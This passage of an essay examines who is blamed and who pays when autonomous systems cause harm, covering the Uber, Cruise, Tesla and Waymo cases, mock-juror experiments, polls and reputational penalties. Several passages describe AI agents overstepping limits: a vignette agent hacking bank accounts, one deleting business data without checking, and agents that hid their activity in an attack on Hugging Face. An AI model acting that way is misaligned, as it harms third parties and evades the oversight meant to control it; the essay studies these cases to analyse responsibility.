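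The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, put Vasquez's inattention first but also criticised Uber's approach to safety. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers looking at their phones.

People are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs their help, so Uber could have foreseen that some of its drivers would stop paying attention. But Vasquez's mistake was on video and was hers alone, while Uber's was the sum of many decisions by engineers and managers. Prosecutors will usually find a mistake like Vasquez's much easier to prove.

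Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had welcomed Uber to the state, suspended its testing there. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the following spring.

Because of the crash, Uber stopped all testing on public roads for about nine months. It also closed its Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Two years later it handed its self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora, and invested $400 million in the company as part of the deal. The crash may have contributed to that decision, but the unit had always lost money, and by then the pandemic had badly damaged Uber's main business.

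### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side collision, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

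Cruise could reasonably blame the other driver for the first impact, but it had nobody else to blame for the dragging, since its own software had moved the car and there was no safety driver. It settled with the woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

Cruise got into much more trouble for how it reported the incident than for the incident itself. Its leaders knew about the dragging by the following morning, but the company showed journalists footage that stopped before it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. On a video call with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, staff played the full footage but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection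 may have kept the officials from seeing the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone.

Cruise eventually paid three penalties totaling about $2.1 million: $1.5 million from NHTSA, $500,000 from federal prosecutors and $112,500 from California's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides. All three were for what Cruise had told officials or failed to tell them, not for dragging the woman.

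The $500,000 was a criminal penalty under an agreement that let Cruise avoid a trial. Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors did not have to consider whether software can have criminal intent, because people wrote the report. Similarly, a company whose AI agent does something terrible may be more likely to be prosecuted for lying about it than for the act itself.

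The suspension of Cruise's permits is harder to explain. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Many people in San Francisco were already angry about driverless taxis, and some had been disabling them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. City officials were unhappy too. According to a California State Assembly paper, the county's transportation authority asked the utilities commission in January 2023 to reject an expansion by Waymo, Cruise's main rival, citing emergency calls about cars that had stopped in traffic. The commission let both companies expand that August anyway.

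Public anger had not stopped driverless taxis before the crash. Outrage over the dragging could not have caused the suspension, because most people first heard about the dragging from the DMV's order. The general hostility may have made officials less patient with Cruise, but they also had a legal ground they had lacked in August.

It is hard to say whether regulators would have suspended the permits if Cruise had been honest. The dragging alone might have justified it, since every Cruise car ran similar software and could have done the same thing. But regulators depend on the makers of driverless cars for information, and they can hardly supervise a company whose reports they don't believe.

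Cruise took all its driverless cars off American roads two days after the order and recalled 950 of them to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. It never regained its California driverless permits.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. InsideEVs' *Waymo’s Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco* reports that GM had invested $10 billion in Cruise, and quotes GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, as saying that robotaxis were not the company's "core business". The three penalties totaled about one five-thousandth of that investment. GM attributed the decision to costs and competition, and it might have stopped even without the crash. But Cruise's driverless service had been off the road for more than a year while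 Waymo grew, which made it much harder for Cruise to compete.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must keep watching the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

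McGee was obviously at fault, and he settled with the victims separately. They sued Tesla, arguing that it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for and exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the company's total of roughly $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

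Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. Defendants who post a bond can usually delay payment until the appeal is decided, so Tesla has probably paid nothing yet.

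The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not pay punitive damages because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This seems wrong as a general principle. The split of fault determines how much of the victims' loss each party must pay, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company could be a third responsible for a death and still have behaved very badly. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would be a good reason to cancel the award if the appeal court agreed.

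The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla. Electrek reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net compensatory damages". If that phrase means Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models. In Tesla's case, he and the attorneys general of two other states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that their brief drew controversy because, about three weeks before they filed it, Uthmeier's fundraising committee accepted $25,000 from a political committee linked to a firm that lobbies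 for Tesla. Jason Garcia, the journalist who first pointed out the timing, cautioned that the firm has many clients and that nobody can be sure the donation was connected to Tesla.

The wider public's reaction to the verdict is hard to isolate. Tesla's sales fell in 2025, but many people were avoiding its cars because of Elon Musk's politics.

Tesla settled several similar lawsuits after the verdict, presumably because it had become more afraid of juries. Regulators prompted the clearest changes to Autopilot itself. In December 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. It later stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing after the DMV threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars there for 30 days. That suspension, in Tesla's largest American market, could have cost it far more than the full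 verdict, which amounts to about one day of its revenue.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities and regions. Most of its trouble has come from cars repeating the same mistakes, often without hurting anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but might not stop.

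A driverless car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and had minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

Waymo's most persistent problem has been road works. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones near Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19, and that seven more cars did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the fault occurred because the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

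The fix did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that after Waymo returned to the freeways, there were eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The fleet had grown, and the two recalls may not count incidents in the same way, but Waymo had still not solved the problem.

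There is little doubt that Waymo is responsible for these cars, since it designed the driving system, owns every vehicle in the recalls and has no driver in the front seat to share the blame. Yet it does not appear to have paid a large verdict or a federal fine over them. A recall does not itself impose a fine, and Waymo can often fix the recalled cars by sending them new software.

Waymo faced a much harsher reaction in November. On November 10, one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that somebody filmed it, and that another Waymo drove around the city the same day with a parking ticket on its windshield. The next day, the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California.

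The viral video of Waymo's encounter with the highway patrol was probably not the main reason for the freeway ban, although the timing makes it look that way. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the encounter to November 6, five days before the ban, but Maxwell's date fits better with the recall documents. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The department had already imposed restrictions after the May incidents. The department said the encounter contributed to the order, but the encounter would have been evidence of a problem even if nobody had filmed it.

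Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the DMV has no power outside California. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo had good legal reasons to go further than the order required. If one of its cars had killed a road worker in Phoenix a week after Californian officials called the same software an imminent hazard, Waymo could hardly have argued to a jury that the death was unforeseeable.

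At the end of November, it issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was over closed freeway lanes, and the other was because the cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. For now, its remedy for the freeway problem is to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, restrictions could do harm by moving passengers into more dangerous cars. But that figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, so it is weak evidence of the risk to a road crew on a freeway at night. Waymo can also avoid that risk without giving up the rest of its service.

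### Why police could not ticket a driverless car

Until July 2026, a Californian police officer who saw a driverless car break a traffic law could do almost nothing about it. During a drunk-driving operation in San Bruno, officers stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and spoke to a company employee through the car. According to Particle News, they couldn't write a ticket because the form had no place for a car without a human driver. State law tied tickets for moving violations to a "driver", which Wheelfront reports police departments took to mean a human.

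Legislators chose to leave this gap. Texas, for instance, treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is in the car. California could already fine Waymo for illegal parking, because a parking ticket doesn't have to be handed to a driver.

Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on July 1, 2026, lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* calls these notices tickets, but they carry no fine.

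California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains how noncompliance notices work. An officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers, give it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. The company must then pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the incident as dangerous. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit. Repeated or severe violations can also put the permit at risk.

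Making the company deliver the complaint against itself is slightly odd, though a company would be foolish to risk its permit by hiding one. The DMV does not appear to have published the number of notices, so it is hard to tell how much police use them. It is also unclear whether any notice contributed to the freeway ban.

Waymo's parking record suggests that the fine critics wanted would not have achieved much. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) found that its cars got 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by July 19. Waymo was also giving many more rides, so it may not have parked worse per trip. Electrek (2026) puts the fines since the start of 2025 at $957,008, about $115 per ticket, yet Waymo's cars kept getting tickets. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told Electrek that the cost of a ticket "is nothing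 to Waymo".

A notice can do more than a ticket because it goes to the DMV, which controls the permit, but only if the DMV is willing to act on it.

### Which cost was largest?

Fines were not the largest cost in any of these four cases. A jury ordered Tesla to pay large punitive damages, though they are small beside its revenue. Uber, Cruise and Waymo lost more from being unable to use their cars than from fines.

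Comparing Cruise with Waymo also helps to separate harm from concealment. The DMV restricted Waymo when nobody had been hurt on the freeways and without accusing it of hiding anything, so a company can lose part of its permit over danger alone. Cruise lost all its driverless operations in the state. Its cars had done something worse, but the DMV also had reason to doubt everything else Cruise told it.

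Permits are powerful because they shift the burden of proof to the company. In a lawsuit, the claimant has to prove a case before the company pays anything, which took Benavides' family six years. The DMV took Waymo off the freeways at once, and Waymo must now convince the department that it has fixed the problem. Developers of AI agents don't need such a permit in the United States, so California had to sue OpenAI to seek changes in its conduct after the attack on Hugging Face. No judge has yet ruled on the state's requests.

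| Case | Who paid or took the punishment | Known legal cost | What the company changed | Largest cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | The safety driver got probation; Uber settled with the family | Undisclosed settlement, no criminal penalty for Uber | Two people in each car, emergency braking left on | Nine months without road tests |
| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise | About $2.1 million in penalties and a reported $8–12 million settlement | New collision software and new leaders, then an end to the taxi business | Lost permits, which contributed to GM's withdrawal |
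| Tesla, 2019 crash | The driver settled; Tesla is appealing | About $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages | Settled similar lawsuits; regulators forced changes to warnings and marketing | Damages, if the verdict survives |
| Waymo, 2025–2026 | Waymo | $957,008 in San Francisco parking fines, no large verdict | Repeated recalls and no freeway rides | Lost permission to use California's freeways |

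## Whom do people blame when an autonomous system does harm?

After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the safety driver got probation and Uber faced no charge. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

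Elish drew the idea from real accidents, including the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled a plane they suddenly had to fly themselves. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors, though automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

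The pilots and Uber's driver did make mistakes. Elish argues that people in their position get more than their share of the blame, but case studies cannot really show that. A fair test would compare two accidents that differ only in whether a human or a machine made the mistake.

In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with the makers of such cars.

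The Tesla verdict partly fits this, since the jury blamed the driver more than the company. But the jury also awarded punitive damages, which shows that jurors can put most of the fault on a driver and still want to punish the manufacturer.

In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, published in 2023, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. Discrimination may be a special case, since much of what people object to is the motive. A human employee who wipes the wrong database is usually just careless, so replacing him with software removes less of the reason for anger.

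### When the AI chooses the method

Unlike cars and hiring software, which have narrow jobs, an AI agent can often choose how to carry out a task. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how much this affects blame. In their first experiment, 50 people from Britain and the United States read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45.

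Two larger experiments, with about 160 people each, varied who chose what and then swapped the roles of human and AI.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user told an AI to hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| An AI told a human to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
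| An AI asked for money and the human chose hacking | 94 | 25 |

Blame on the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, and barely changed further when the AI also chose the goal. The Australian who asked his agent for a place in a gym class was in roughly the same position as the user who asked for money, so he could expect a good deal of sympathy, but not complete forgiveness.

People also judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same decision to hack (94 versus 74). A company that replaces an employee with an AI agent may therefore face less anger over the same act, as Bigman's results also suggest.

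These results seem to contradict the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the nearest human got less blame than the machine. But the user who asked for money had done nothing obviously wrong, while Awad's drivers had made a mistake. Perhaps people blame the nearby human more than the machine only if they can point to something that person did wrong.

In a fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer had skipped safety tests and the user had innocently asked for money. Participants thought the developer had caused the harm about as much as the AI had, even though the AI did the hacking. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. So people can blame an AI system without excusing the company that made it.

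In another version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors, and a malicious user then ordered the hacking. Participants judged this developer about as harshly as the one that skipped the tests, which might mean that a company does not reduce public blame by avoiding knowledge of what its product can do. But the malicious user may have drawn blame away from the developer, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether people care what a developer knew.

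The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Many real agents have this structure, including the one that took the gym place. The tool got 79 points of blame and the model 70. The innocent user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing as before. This gives a lawyer for the user a reason to explain the software's parts in detail.

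Participants in these experiments rated each party on a separate scale, so they could give every party 80 points, whereas a jury that divides fault must assign shares that add up to 100%.

### Where jurors put the AI's share

When a jury divides fault, it cannot assign any to software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what jurors do with the blame they would have put on the AI. Each of 199 American mock jurors judged two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deleted business data, and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

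In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. They did so in 37% of answers about the deleted data, but in fewer than 10% of answers about a harmful weight-loss plan, where the AI had recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers wrote the weight-loss case so that the deploying company did nothing to cause the harm. People seem to blame the AI more when its company has also contributed to the harm.

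Three participants initially divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way, assigning 10% to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the deployer and 15% to the AI. The table shows their second answers and what each would mean for a $100,000 loss if every defendant paid only its own share.

| Juror | Victim | User | Deployer | Deployer pays | Victim can recover at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
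| A | 10% | 35% | 55% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| B | 12% | 41% | 47% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| C | 25% | 45% | 30% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the other parties in proportion to the blame each already had. Juror C, after learning only that software cannot be at fault, reduced the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's.

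Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". By their broadest measure, it happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. That count includes people like Juror B, who spread the AI's share proportionally, as American courts usually do with a share that nobody can collect. Without the proportional answers, the figure is 27%, which is a better estimate of how often the victim or user lost out unfairly.

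Even that figure may be too high, because nobody in the experiment divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift may come from people changing their minds the second time. But the broader figure shows that few jurors automatically assign a company its software's share of the fault. A company therefore might not pay for that share, even in California, where AB 316 bars the autonomy defence.

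When participants did not have the option of blaming the AI, they assigned the victim of the deleted data 41% of the fault on average. The researchers had intended him to seem about half responsible, so this figure does not show how much people would blame real victims. It does suggest that a firm in PocketOS's position should expect questions about its backups.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Under that rule, a victim can collect the full loss, minus their own share, from any one defendant at fault. This would help the victim if jurors moved blame to a user who could not pay, but not in the 23 answers where the extra blame went only to the victim.

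The third round tested one objection to such a rule, that jurors might invent a little fault for a company so that the victim gets paid. Participants learned how the law turned fault into money, and watched a calculator update as they typed. Under some rules, one percentage point could matter a great deal. For instance, a victim who was 50% at fault would get nothing. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a comparison group whose rules had no thresholds. One person cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before.

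Mock jurors rarely adjusted the facts to get the result they wanted, at least when the victim was imaginary. They would be more tempted to do so with an injured person in the courtroom. The researchers also did not tell them how rich the defendants were, which real jurors can often guess.

### When a person overrules the AI

Medicine offers a more direct test of the moral crumple zone, because the AI usually gives advice and a human makes the decision. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published a randomised study in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered two malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died.

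Each participant got one of five versions. In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient against the radiologist when the story did not mention AI. That share fell only about six points, to 50%, when an AI had also missed the bleeding, but rose almost 20 points, to nearly three-quarters, when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Bernstein suspects that without this information, people think of AI as "magic". If so, a company that oversells its product may be exposing the people who supervise it to more blame.

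The same group then varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study of 282 mock jurors, published in March 2026, in which a radiologist overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a scan. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI, nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before the AI. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases, but seemed more careful after the extra reading.

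People judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice if the AI recommended standard treatment, but not if it recommended something unusual. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, the decision of a hypothetical doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, a doctor who accepted it scored 5.45 and one who rejected it scored 4.74. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the two scored about the same. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found much the same with 2,000 Americans in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

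Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts and have no malpractice juries. The doctors rated accepting the standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31, so the effect is not limited to laypeople. They answered in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

An engineer who dismisses a correct alert from an automated monitor is in much the same position as the radiologist. If a company has a person approve every step its agent takes, it may prevent some accidents, but a jury can blame that person for the accidents that still happen.

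Whether blaming a person saves the company money depends on who that person is. An employer is usually liable for its employees' carelessness, so blame that falls on an engineer may protect the company's reputation, or keep it out of criminal court, without reducing the damages it owes. Blame that falls on a customer does reduce those damages, as it did for Tesla.

The malpractice experiments did not give participants the option of blaming the hospital or the AI's developer. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, a survey of patients having prostate scans, respondents held the hospital most accountable for a wrong diagnosis made with AI, then the radiologist, then the developer.

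### What the 2026 polls measured

Three national polls in September 2026 found that Americans viewed AI negatively. They were Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026); and an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, reported in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). An earlier poll of 2,000 adults, Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), included a question about who should pay.

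| Opinion | Question | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 74% not so much or not at all | Quinnipiac |
| Distrust | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Support for rules | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows them down? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac |
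| Support for rules | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important | AP-NORC |
| Who should pay | Should people be able to hold developers or deployers liable, or should Congress protect the companies? | 59% liable, 20% protect, 21% unsure | Demand Progress |

The questions in the table are paraphrased, and the exact wording matters most for the one on liability. One option was that people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to claim damages. The other was that Congress should shield companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and only 59% chose liability even though this wording made legal protection sound very unattractive.

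That is still a clear majority, but the question was about a right to sue over bad advice, so the result doesn't show whether people think OpenAI should compensate Hugging Face for what an agent did. An older poll, the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, found that 73% of voters supported holding AI companies liable. The most comparable figure from Demand Progress is 62% of registered voters. The two polls asked different questions, which may explain the gap.

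People who distrust a company don't necessarily think it should pay for a particular accident. Someone could distrust OpenAI's leaders, want strict testing of every model, and still blame the man at the gym for what his agent did to a stranger. People also support safety standards partly to prevent accidents, so we can infer little from that support about who they think should bear the cost of one.

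People can also divide payment differently from blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gabriel Lima and others, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected the developers to pay more.

Americans also worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents, by 52% to 33% in Quinnipiac's polling. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order that month. In March, only 12% of respondents in Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) held the platform most responsible for harmful AI-generated political content it carried, which suggests that people don't blame a company first just because it is a large technology company.

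The general pessimism about AI in the September figures seems to predate the summer's hacks. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll from March, months before the attack on Hugging Face, in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September it was 53%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39% in a month, which is too small a change to mean much given the three-point margin of error. It is unclear whether the hacks changed views about liability, because the Demand Progress poll came before them and there is no later poll on the same question.

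### From a short story to a verdict

Real jurors hear days or weeks of evidence, see the company's internal messages, listen to lawyers dispute the facts, and then have to agree with one another. Carro and Lagnado's participants read a short story with no disputed facts and earned less than a pound. AJMC (2026), a medical journal's news site, notes that the study of repeated scan readings cannot predict real outcomes. The 75% figure is not an estimate of how many actual juries would find against a radiologist who looked once. The difference between the two versions of the story is more reliable than either percentage, because only the radiologist's procedure changed.

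Jurors' opinions matter even in cases that settle before trial. According to Penn State's account, most malpractice claims settle, and one of the researchers, the law professor Brian Sheppard, thinks such findings could help a hospital decide whether to do so. Lawyers for an AI company also have to guess how a jury would react. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects jurors to treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards. This is one consultant's opinion, but Carro and Lagnado's participants did think that a developer could foresee the hacking better than the malicious user who ordered it.

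A company might prefer to describe its agent as acting independently. One of Nguyen's mock jurors gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anybody, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI less of the fault because the company was responsible for training it properly. A person can hold either view without believing that software has a mind, and participants who thought AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame them.

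None of these experiments changed only the words used to describe the agent, so it is uncertain how much a phrase like "rogue AI" helps a defendant. A claimant's lawyer who stresses how cunningly OpenAI's agents hid their activity makes the attack sound serious, but may also make it sound like the agents' own doing. The lawyer would probably do better to focus mainly on people's decisions, such as switching off safeguards and leaving the monitors off.

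## Does public anger cost a company anything?

People who blame a company in a survey cost it money only if they act on that opinion, for instance by cancelling a subscription or charging it more for a loan. Economists call the resulting loss, not counting legal penalties, the reputational penalty. They have measured it for decades, though mostly among polluters, banks and companies that falsified their accounts.

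### Putting a price on lost trust

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn. News of wrongdoing lowers the price partly because investors expect fines and damages, and partly because they expect customers, lenders and suppliers to treat the company less favourably. Economists can usually find out what the company had to pay, so they subtract that from the fall in its market value and attribute the rest to lost trust.

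Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally move in line with the market. A regulator announces that the company misled its customers, fines it $40 million and orders it to pay them $60 million in compensation. The market rises 0.5% that day, but the company's shares fall 2.5%. The shares have done 3% worse than expected, a loss of $300 million. Subtracting the $100 million the company has to pay leaves a reputational penalty of $200 million.

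This works only if investors know the size of the legal bill that day. In the United States, news of a case usually comes out in stages, from the first rumours to the last shareholder lawsuit, and the share price may move at each stage. A company can also lose value because it has to stop doing something profitable, even if everybody still trusts it.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of this by studying Britain. Until early 2011, British regulators normally announced a case of financial misconduct only after closing it and setting the penalty, and shareholders rarely sued afterwards. Of 341 announcements, the researchers kept 40 that concerned listed companies and had no leaks or other news that could distort the result.

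The companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, and the researchers ruled out lost profits from the banned activity as the explanation. Fines and compensation together averaged 0.26% of the companies' value, consistent with The Times's 2009 claim that firms saw the regulator's fines as "a footling expense".

### Customers, investors and everybody else

The reputational penalty for accounting fraud is also large. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and lost reputation cost over 7.5 times as much.

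According to the University of Washington, where Karpoff worked, for every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out and another $3.08 on top. Of that $3.08, 36 cents was for legal penalties and $2.71 was for lost reputation. A company that had exaggerated its value by $100 million would therefore lose about $271 million through damage to its reputation. It would also lose the original $100 million, but that isn't a punishment, because the value was never real.

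For pollution, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares fell by only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the average fall was 0.62%, while the legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value. One likely reason the fall was smaller than the penalties is that investors who hear an accusation don't yet know whether the company will have to pay. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty.

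The usual explanation is that a company's reputation matters to the people who deal with it. Investors who discover that a company lied in its accounts have good reason to doubt its next accounts. But paint customers get the same paint whether or not the factory has poisoned a river, and they may never hear about the pollution.

Armour and his co-authors found the same split in their sample. In 26 cases the company had wronged its customers or investors, and its shares fell by 2.62% on average. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering, and its shares rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. With only 14 cases, the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a fall of about 2%. This is weak evidence on its own, but the pollution studies support it.

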